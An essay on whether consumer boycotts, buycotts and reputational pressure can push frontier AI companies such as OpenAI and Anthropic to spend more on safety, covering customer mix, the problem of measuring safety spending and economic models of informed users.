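# Consumer boycotts and reputational pressure as ways to make AI companies spend more on safety

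## What boycotts and reputational pressure are, and who an AI company's customers are

A consumer boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a company's product until the company meets a demand, or as punishment for something it has done. The name comes from Captain Charles Boycott, a land agent in the west of Ireland. In 1880, during a dispute over rents and evictions, local people stopped working for him and trading with him. Campaigners have since used boycotts against bus lines, grape growers, tuna canners and coffee chains, and the 2026 campaign to cancel ChatGPT extended them to AI developers.

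Supporters of such campaigns hope that customers can make frontier AI companies spend more on safety, but sceptics doubt it. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that a company devotes to preventing harm from its AI systems, plus the delays it accepts for that purpose. Delays count because a company gives up sales while it holds back a finished model for more testing.

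### Boycotts, buycotts, advertiser boycotts and reputation

From December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for more than a year to protest segregated seating. This was a boycott because they had agreed to act together. The First Amendment Encyclopedia, an American reference work on free speech, distinguishes one consumer's choice of where to shop from the action of a group that agrees not to buy and tries to persuade others to join. Someone who drops ChatGPT because a rival model writes better code is not boycotting, and neither is someone who quietly cancels in disgust after a news story. The company loses the same monthly fee as it would from a boycotter, but nobody has told its managers what would win the customer back.

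According to the same encyclopedia, one question the US Supreme Court weighs in boycott cases is whether economic damage to the target is the goal or the means. The difference also matters to managers, who can end a boycott that has a demand by meeting it. If the organisers want only to punish, managers have nothing to offer them and may sensibly decide to wait.

In a buycott, the reverse of a boycott, people deliberately buy from a company to reward its conduct. A company can face both in the same week. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* examines a case from 2020, when the head of Goya Foods, an American food company, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a buycott. A campaign that urges people to leave one chatbot for a named rival combines both, since it moves money from one company to another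 whose conduct the organisers prefer.

In an advertiser boycott, companies withhold advertising from a platform because of its conduct or content. In July 2020, for instance, a large group of companies stopped buying advertisements on Facebook over its handling of hate speech. The platform's users need not do anything, although their complaints may have prompted the advertisers to act.

Reputational pressure is the threat that bad publicity will lose a company support from customers, investors, staff or governments, whether or not sales fall. For example, a sought-after researcher might turn down a job at an AI company because friends would disapprove, even if the company has not lost a single subscriber. The United Church of Christ's *Boycott Basics*, a guide from an American Protestant denomination, describes several effects of this kind. Friends ask managers awkward questions, morale drops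 among employees who dislike working for a firm that the press and their neighbours criticise, recruitment gets harder, and managers spend time on the dispute instead of the business. The guide credits these effects, together with lost sales, with bringing many firms to negotiate, but it is an advocate's account and does not establish how much each effect contributed.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms for what dissatisfied customers can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means that a customer stops buying or a member of an organization resigns. Voice means complaining to management or to anyone who might put pressure on it.

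Exit reduces a company's revenue, but managers learn little from it about why customers left. Fifty thousand cancelled subscriptions reduce revenue by the same amount whether people left over a price rise, a rival's new model or a safety scandal, and managers have to guess which. Customers who use voice give their reasons, but managers can ignore them at little risk unless they believe that those customers might leave. The possibility of exit therefore makes managers take voice more seriously. It also means that fewer people use voice, because those who can leave easily often do so without stopping to argue, and Hirschman thought that the customers who cared most about quality were often the first to go. This complicates AI boycotts, because if the users who worry most about safety all move to a rival and stay there, managers at the company they left will hear less about safety from the users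 who remain.

A boycott tries to get the benefits of both exit and voice. Participants leave, say why, and state the condition for their return. In a buycott, they also deliberately buy from a company that already meets that condition. Reputational pressure is mostly voice, directed at a wider audience than the company's managers.

Hirschman made two further observations that bear on companies with very large customer bases. He argued that a firm is best off with a mix of alert and inert customers, because the alert ones warn management of a problem by leaving, while the inert ones keep paying and so give it time to fix the problem. On this view, a boycott can be useful without driving away every customer, and one that did drive them all away might leave the company no money for repairs. He also observed that a firm may lose no revenue if new customers arrive as fast as the old ones leave.

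### The customers of a frontier AI company

ChatGPT grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to about 1.2 billion in early December, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). More than 100 million of them, roughly one in twelve, are paying subscribers.

The other eleven are free users. They have no payment to withhold, but they can put pressure on a company by leaving, which shrinks the audience it can show to advertisers and investors, and by telling other people why they left.

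Individual subscribers pay a monthly fee for a better version of the product. OpenAI sells them Plus and Pro plans, and sells organisations Business and Enterprise plans, according to its December 2026 product announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Subscribers can cut off revenue directly, but each fee is small relative to the company's income, so the pressure depends on a great many people cancelling at about the same time. The number who could take part is uncertain. In February, OpenAI counted more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item. The December total of paying users combines the two groups, and Faisal notes that OpenAI has not given the split.

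Some businesses pay for seats, which are accounts for their employees. Others pay for API access, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and are billed by usage. OpenAI had more than 2 million business customers by August 2026, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). A business can move its spending to a rival or write safety conditions into its contract, and one large business may have more influence than many individual subscribers.

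Anthropic is a strong example of that last point. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, which describes a company's finances before it sells shares to the public. Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that about 80 per cent of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use. According to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year, 250 pay at least $10 million, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months. Those five customers therefore provided a larger share of revenue than all sources other than businesses paying by use, which together provided about a fifth, although the two figures cover slightly different periods.

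These customers can also leave easily, on paper. Many of Anthropic's contracts let the buyer reduce usage or terminate with little or no notice. According to Kahn, the company is trying to change this by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. Customers who accept give up exit for the length of the deal and can use only voice.

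Some customers buy an AI company's products through intermediaries. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud-computing customers. Fried points out that these three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. They therefore have their own reasons to want Anthropic to prosper, or not to. Organisers who want to reach firms that buy Claude this way have to persuade purchasing departments, which is a different task from persuading individual app users.

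The mix of customers also differs from company to company. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by Emarketer, a market-research firm, that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. A campaign aimed at ordinary users could recruit from tens of millions of people if it targeted OpenAI, but from far fewer if it targeted Anthropic, whose revenue comes mostly from other customers.

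Governments buy user licences and model access for their offices, and sometimes for their armed forces and intelligence services. Like any other large buyer, a government can refuse or cancel a contract, but unlike other customers, it can also change the law. Its pressure may not favour safety, because a ministry may want a model with fewer restrictions than the company wants.

Advertisers are the newest group of customers, and they matter only where a chatbot carries advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising as one of the company's four sources of income, along with consumer subscriptions, enterprise sales and usage-based API access. By the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were using ChatGPT, and their spending had reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after ads launched. Advertisers can quickly and publicly move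 their budgets to another platform, which costs the company money and embarrasses it.

### Five premises

The case for customer pressure as a way to raise safety spending is a chain of five premises.

1. Customers learn which companies fall short on safety. Some fact about a company's conduct has to reach the people who buy from it, in a form that lets them compare it with its rivals.
2. Enough of them act. Knowing and disapproving are not sufficient; people have to cancel, switch or withhold a contract, and keep it up. How many is enough depends on who they are, as Anthropic's five largest customers show.
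3. The action costs the company. What it loses must exceed what it gains over the same period from new customers and from any buycott in its favour, and the difference must be large enough for managers to care.
4. The company gives in. Its managers have to decide that a concession, meaning a change in the direction that the critics demanded, is cheaper than waiting for the anger to pass.
5. What it gives is safety work that lasts. An apology is a concession, and so is dropping an unpopular contract, but neither puts more staff or computing power into preventing harm. Even a real increase does little if the company reverses it once attention has moved on.

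The case fails if any one of these five premises is false, so it can be unlikely even when each premise is likely. Suppose a supporter of boycotts gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, provided that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the power of five, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the real chances for a particular campaign could be much higher or lower. But evidence for one premise, such as hundreds of thousands of cancellations, settles little about safety spending because the other four could still fail.

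Supporters reply, with good reason, that damage to a company's reputation can put pressure on managers even if customers stay and revenue doesn't fall. If employees grow ashamed of their employer, or investors begin to expect trouble from regulators, managers may have reason to give in while sales are still rising. This also requires less knowledge from ordinary customers, because it is enough for journalists, staff or officials to learn where a company falls short. Some of them are much better placed to judge than a person who uses a chatbot to write emails. A boycott that few people join can start this process if the press reports it. Managers may even concede to the threat before anyone has cancelled, so the pressure can work without affecting sales figures.

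Reputational pressure still depends on the last two premises. Managers who fear for the company's reputation have to decide to give in, and they can instead try to repair it through advertising, a published set of principles or a well-chosen donation, without changing safety spending. Those measures are less useful against lost revenue.

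## What counts as safety spending, and how much of it there is

Judging whether a campaign has raised safety spending requires a definition of the term. Safety spending is meant to prevent injury to users or other people, so spending to prevent losses that fall only on the company does not count. It includes only the amount a company spends beyond what it would have spent on an equally capable product if it had ignored the danger. Accountants call this extra amount the incremental cost.

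Managers' motives don't affect whether spending counts as safety spending. If a company hires fifty testers only because it fears bad headlines, the testers still count, because this is the kind of spending a boycott is meant to cause.

### Hard cases

Many chatbots run behind content filters, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The same filter can prevent harm, by blocking instructions for making a nerve agent, and protect the brand, by stopping the chatbot from swearing or recommending a competitor. To count only the safety spending, the company would have to divide the filter's cost according to what it blocks. Strict filters also refuse some harmless requests, and the revenue lost when annoyed customers leave is part of the cost, although it isn't recorded as spending.

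Security for model weights raises a similar problem. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so protecting them prevents harm. But the company would protect them even if the model were harmless, because they are among the most valuable things it owns. Only spending beyond that commercial level counts as safety spending, such as the extra cost of keeping out a foreign intelligence service when ordinary corporate defences would have kept out rival firms.

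Some training makes a model both safer and more useful, so a company can inflate any total it reports for safety spending by counting the full cost of that training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and also to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. Suppose a company spends $100 million on such training and would have spent $90 million if it had cared only about usefulness. Its safety spending is then $10 million, but it could report the whole $100 million.

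Under this rule, a researcher who finds a way to make a model both safer and more useful at no extra cost adds nothing to safety spending, even though no result could be better. Spending measures effort, and the same effort can produce very different amounts of safety.

Delaying a release costs a company any profit it would have earned in the meantime. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would have raised sales by 5 per cent, a month's delay would cost about $280 million in revenue, minus the expense of running the model. The 5 per cent is a guess, and any estimate of a delay's cost will rely on a similar guess.

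Delay counts as safety spending only when the model was otherwise ready and the company chose to wait. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The sales it gave up are safety spending. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic lost sales from that interruption too, but the government imposed it, so it is not evidence of what the company was willing to give up.

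### Why company accounts do not give a total

Public companies have to publish audited accounts, and this now applies to more AI developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and that OpenAI is likely to follow in 2027. By late November, Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

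Such accounts usually group costs by function, such as serving customers, research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. American accounting rules do not require a separate line for safety, so safety spending is spread across these categories. The salary of a researcher who studies deception in models goes under research and development, as does that of a colleague who makes the models better at coding. The computing power that runs a content filter is a cost of serving customers. Income lost to delay does not appear at all, because accounts record only what a company earned and spent. Google's AI costs are even harder to find because its parent company's accounts also cover a search engine and an advertising business.

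Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty concerns how they make decisions, and they can fulfil it without publishing a safety budget.

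A company might volunteer a total, but the figure would probably depend on the audience. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Investors may dislike such costs, but if the company faced a boycott, it would have reason to make them look as large as possible.

### Counting staff

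Without a total, outsiders have tried to measure individual inputs, and people are the easiest to count. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the leading developers' safety staffing and compared the investment to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies employ more than 11,000 people, so the share is about 3.4 per cent.

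About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. More than half the total depends on who counts as a safety worker at one company. Mentat objects that the count has no clear definition of what it measures. It leaves out people who work on safety part of the time, such as an engineer who spends two days a week testing a model for dangerous abilities. It also compares safety staff with the whole workforce, including sales and human resources, and their share of research staff alone would be higher. A company could raise its figure by moving its content moderators into a department with "safety" in its name.

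Headcounts also leave out computing power, which may be the largest expense. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion. One per cent of that is $8 billion, enough to pay each of the 373 people Olson counted more than $21 million. A company could greatly increase or cut the computing power it gives to safety research without hiring or dismissing anyone.

### Counting publications

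*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a count posted online in January, used published research as its measure. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, dating from 2016 to 2025. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The author then labelled each item as safety or not and fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that a new publication concerned safety had changed over time.

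Anthropic's curve fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging only recent work might rank it equal to OpenAI.

That conclusion is weak. Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate blog, which the count did not cover. The author also acknowledges that the company's safety work may have held steady while its product teams published more. The companies' margins of error overlap or nearly overlap. The method also counts a short blog post as much as a year-long project. Google DeepMind's share looks low partly because it publishes a lot of research in the natural sciences.

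Even a perfect count of publications would probably overstate the share of developers' research that goes to safety. Developers rarely publish research that would help a rival build a more capable model, but they can share most safety research at little commercial risk. If a campaign pressed companies on this measure, they might publish more safety papers without doing more safety research.

### Computing power and the promise of 20 per cent

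Computing power, or compute, comes closer to what safety researchers need, because AI companies ration it among their own teams. It is also the one input of which a leading developer has publicly promised safety research a share. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured to this problem over four years.

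The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reset each quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets.

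Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. But another said the shortage went back to the team's beginning.

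Nobody has established how much the team received, partly because nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. The source said that OpenAI could also have given it 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth, but offered this only as a possible schedule, not as an estimate of what the team received.

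The wording gave OpenAI two more ways to keep its pledge while using less compute on alignment than readers might expect. First, OpenAI promised a share of the compute "secured to date", an amount fixed as of July 2023, while it went on buying more. If that amount was 100 units, the pledge was for 20. If OpenAI's capacity had grown tenfold by the fourth year, it could have kept its promise with 2 per cent of the total. Second, OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. It could have argued that compute used elsewhere in the company counted towards the 20 per cent, and outsiders could not have checked.

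### Outside grades

A grade can cover conduct that no single input captures, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. As of early December, the latest edition was Summer 2026, published in July.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. They used public documents, press reports, test results and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, using a written standard for each letter grade. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score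 for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade (Winter 2025) | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | D+ |
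| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | none | F | D- |

Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest domain across the industry. The three leading companies did much better at sharing information. Reviewers criticised several companies, including the three leaders, for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development.

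None of the Index's 37 indicators is a safety budget, which limits its use as a measure of spending. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, and one of its indicators is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. A company could therefore raise its grade at almost no cost by publishing documents it already has. The institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, so a company could double that investment and get no credit. The institute also has to assume that official company statements are true.

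Small changes in a grade mean little on their own. Between the two editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on military use of AI and one on how companies respond to serious incidents. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may reflect those changes as well as its conduct.

Which company a campaign should press also depends on which of the three measures it uses. Anthropic has the best grade, OpenAI has the most safety staff by Olson's count, and OpenAI's trend in publications is better than Anthropic's. Organisers could cite one measure to justify targeting almost any of the leading companies, and that company could cite another in its defence. The case against xAI is stronger because it had two or three safety staff by Olson's count and the Index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

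### A demand that outsiders could check

OpenAI could satisfy a demand to "take safety seriously" by publishing a blog post. Its Superalignment promise was far more specific than such a demand, but it still failed because it lacked a clear figure, a definition of what counted, and an auditor.

The figure should be a share of the company's current computing power, so that it keeps pace with growth, and the company should report it every quarter. It also needs a baseline, because a company that announces 10 per cent may have been at 12 per cent the year before.

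Safety spending is hard to define. In principle it should be measured as incremental cost, but that depends on what a company would have done if it had not cared about harm, which no auditor can look up. A cruder rule would work better in a negotiation. The company would count only projects whose sole purpose is to prevent harm, and publish the list. This understates the total because it leaves out training that makes a model both safer and more useful. But the company cannot inflate the figure by relabelling ordinary product work, and outside researchers can object if a project does not belong on the list.

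The auditor would need accounting skills to compare the company's usage logs with the share it reports, and technical expertise to judge whether a project is really safety research. The company may object that rivals would learn how much computing power it has, but it could show the auditor the totals and publish only the percentage.

Anthropic may soon give outsiders some of the access an auditor would need. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic has committed to third-party audits under its safety framework, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do. Neither commitment covers budgets, but a campaign could ask Anthropic to include them, which is a smaller request than asking a company to admit outsiders for the first time.

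Campaigners need a separate demand for delayed releases, because the share of computing power used for safety doesn't measure delay. They could ask the company to record when each major model was ready, when it went on sale and why the company waited, and to let the auditor see the record.

A full demand might require a company to devote at least 10 per cent of the computing power it uses for research and training each quarter to projects on a published list, and to have an outside auditor confirm this within 60 days. The numbers are only examples. Few people would put all that on a placard, but boycotters can call for more safety spending and leave the details to negotiators, as trade union members do when they march for a pay rise.

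## Whether customers can tell which AI products are safe, and whether they want safety

The case for customer pressure depends on customers learning which companies fall short on safety, and economists have a general reason to doubt that they do. Someone choosing between two chatbots has only the price, the brand and the answers to go on, and can't check how much each company spends on safety, as an auditor with access to its records could.

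### Hidden quality

A credence good is a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, because the driver knows that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part. Much of a chatbot's safety is like this. After a year of daily use, a subscriber still doesn't know how well the model would resist a terrorist's requests or how well the developer protects its weights from thieves.

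*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, explains why high-quality goods tend to disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. In his main example, used-car buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, the average gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

The same can happen to chatbots. Suppose two companies, Careful and Careless, sell equally capable chatbots. Careful spends $20 a month on each subscriber, including $5 on safety, and Careless spends $15. Subscribers would pay $22 a month for a chatbot they knew was safe and $16 for one they knew was unsafe. Safety is worth $6 to them and costs $5, so both sides could gain from it. But subscribers know only that one of the chatbots is safe, not which one, so they will pay the average, $19, for either. At that price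 Careful loses $1 a month on each subscriber, while Careless makes $4. Careful has to drop its safety work or close. Once subscribers realise that no safe chatbot is left, the price falls to $16.

If a careful AI company advertised its safety, a careless competitor could copy the advertisement. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about privacy: consumers cannot reward companies for protecting their data if they cannot tell which companies do so.

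The argument predicts some safety, but too little. Managers may care about safety themselves or fear lawsuits, and some large business customers can afford to run their own tests.

### Harms to users and harms to other people

Users may notice failures that hurt them, such as bad medical advice or a leaked private conversation, but even these can be hard to spot. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), based on a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026, found that 42.4 per cent of users sometimes felt uncertain because they could not tell whether an answer was accurate. More than a third rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident.

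Other failures mostly hurt people who never chose the product. A criminal might use a model to attack a hospital's computers, or developers might lose control of a system. Economists call such harms externalities. Buyers have little selfish reason to pay to prevent them, even if they know which company is careless.

Suppose a company with 100 million subscribers could prevent $12 billion of expected harm a year by spending $1.2 billion, or $12 per subscriber. The total benefit would be ten times the cost. But if the benefit were spread evenly over 8 billion people, each would get $1.50, so a subscriber who cared only about personal benefit would vote against the charge. If paying were voluntary, that subscriber would have even less reason to pay, since one person's $12 would buy $120 of protection, almost all of it for strangers.

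Better information alone could therefore save Careful in the first example, but in this one customers would also have to act out of concern for other people. Many care about strangers, but a campaign that relies on that concern requires more of them than a warning about their own data does.

### What people say and what they choose

Many people say in surveys that they worry about AI. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, surveyed 4,073 adults about AI in financial services in autumn 2025 for *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*. Some 57 per cent said existing laws did not protect them adequately, and fewer than one in ten completely trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly. Among people who use AI, the share who feared that too much technology could be a bad thing rose from 40 to 55 per cent in a year, according to Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping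 the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026).

Stated concern is a poor guide to what people do. F-Secure found that 83.9 per cent of active users worried about at least two problems with chatbots and still used them every week. F-Secure sells security software, so it has an interest in reporting worry, but it has no obvious interest in reporting that worried people keep using chatbots. These users may still care about safety but think the benefits outweigh the risks, or see no safer chatbot to switch to.

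People seem to choose between assistants mostly on usefulness. Morning Consult found that people associate brands with tasks such as research, quick answers and rewriting, and that 75 per cent of AI users pay extra for convenience. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly from technology enthusiasts, and asked respondents to rate nine possible reasons for choosing an assistant. Safety was not on the list, so the ratings cannot show how much it mattered. The nearest item was a product's policy on censorship and content, which helped to attract people to xAI's chatbot, Grok.

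Respondents could also describe their frustrations in their own words, and the most common were false answers and content filtering. Reducing false answers would make a product safer for its users, but loosening its filters might make misuse easier. Customer pressure can therefore work against safety when a safeguard restricts users to protect other people.

Two experiments estimated how much people would pay for privacy, which is the closest either came to measuring demand for safety. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price and in whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored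 content. Zou compared how strongly each feature and each extra dollar affected the choices, and estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. However, respondents didn't have to pay anything, and people often say they would pay more than they actually would.

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment with small amounts of real money. Their 610 participants could let an AI system personalise a shopping task, which paid better but required personal data that might leak. After a leak, a pricing algorithm offered them a worse share of 100 coins, worth $2 in all. When participants knew that the risk was 30 per cent, about half chose personalisation, whether the threat was a leak or a random charge of equal size. When they knew only that the risk was between 10 and 50 per cent, significantly fewer chose personalisation if the threat was a leak than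 if it was a random charge.

Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee a second round without leaks. Anyone who bid more than a randomly drawn price bought the label at that price, so participants had no reason to exaggerate its value to them. On average, they bid more than the label was worth in expected earnings. This is good evidence that people will pay to uncover hidden quality, at least when the label is perfectly reliable and they would bear the harm themselves. But the same paper cites earlier field experiments in which many consumers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy. None of these experiments tested whether people would pay to protect others.

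Zou also reports that about a fifth of users had never heard of Claude, whose developer has the best grade in the AI Safety Index. Among those who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41 per cent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use. That may be partly true, but people who already trusted Claude were probably more likely to try it.

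Among respondents who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59 per cent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 60 per cent trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini. The Index's reviewers ranked the three developers in the same order. Respondents may have been judging the quality of the answers, however, so this agreement is not good evidence that ordinary users can detect safety.

### What ratings, incident reports and news coverage can repair

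Information seems to change behaviour. Zou found that nearly all users were concerned about privacy, and that how much they knew about a company's data policy predicted whether they protected themselves. Safety ratings could give people similar knowledge before they buy. About half of the adults Consumer Reports surveyed said independent audits would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI. But a rating is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and the Index's reviewers cannot see safety budgets. Erlei and colleagues cite studies that found discrepancies between the privacy labels on Apple's app store and what apps did with data.

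Incident reports record failures that have already happened, so they are much more useful for judging frequent, visible harms than rare disasters. Suppose a careless company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. The careless company would still have a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, against 99.5 per cent for the careful one. Five clean years would barely help customers tell the two apart, although one is ten times as dangerous. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them may even have a worse record than one that doesn't look.

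Journalists can uncover conduct that no customer would notice. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples. Google adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one suggested putting glue in pizza sauce. After the *Guardian* reported in 2019 that contractors were listening to Siri recordings, Apple apologised and began asking users for permission. OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after Vox exposed them in 2024. In each case a reporter or user could describe a specific fault, and the company could fix it fairly cheaply. A safety team's lack of computing power is harder to write a news story about and more expensive to fix.

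### Models of informed users

A group of researchers has used evolutionary game theory to study when informed users can make safety profitable. In these models, people and companies interact repeatedly and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a game between users, developers and regulators. Users gain more from a safe product than from an unsafe one, which may even harm them. A developer earns revenue whenever a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs extra, but the developer pays a fine if it is unsafe and the regulator enforces the rules. Regulators benefit when users adopt AI but have to pay for enforcement.

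In the basic version, users cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones, so both make the same sales and revenue drops out of the comparison. Safety pays only if

fine × share of users who adopt × share of regulators who enforce > cost of safety.

With a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, developers pay for safety only if the two shares multiplied together exceed one third. But enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing extra, so they stop enforcing, and developers then stop paying for safety.

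In another version of the model, users know the regulators' reputations and adopt AI only when the regulator is effective. If all developers are safe and all users trust effective regulators, enforcement is worthwhile for the regulator as long as its benefit from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement. With a benefit of 4, safe development survived when enforcement cost 0.5 and failed when it cost 5. This offers limited support for boycotts because informed users, though essential, put pressure on regulators, who then put pressure on companies through fines.

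Correia da Fonseca and colleagues removed the regulator and let users learn about companies from the media. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others follow free but worthless media, whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss, or pay for reliable media, whose verdicts are usually right. With the model's default values, a sale brings in 0.4, safety costs 0.1 and reliable media are right 90 per cent of the time. The company's average profit from an encounter with each type of user is then:

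| Type of user | Profit if the product is safe | Profit if it is unsafe | Gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 0.30 | 0.40 | -0.10 |
| Never adopts | -0.10 | 0 | -0.10 |
| Follows worthless media | 0.10 | 0.20 | -0.10 |
| Follows reliable media | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Only users who follow reliable media make safety profitable, because the others behave the same way whatever the company does. With these payoffs, safety is profitable when more than about 31 per cent of users follow reliable media. If safety cost twice as much, the threshold would be 62.5 per cent. If reliable media were right only 60 per cent of the time, safety would be unprofitable even if every user followed them.

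Even when informed users succeed in making most products safe, they may not stay informed, because users who adopt AI products without paying for information then do better than those who pay. As more users stop paying, unsafe companies take advantage of them, and reliable media become worth paying for again. The simulations often repeated this cycle, but in 38.6 per cent of the starting conditions tested, they ended with no safe products and no users.

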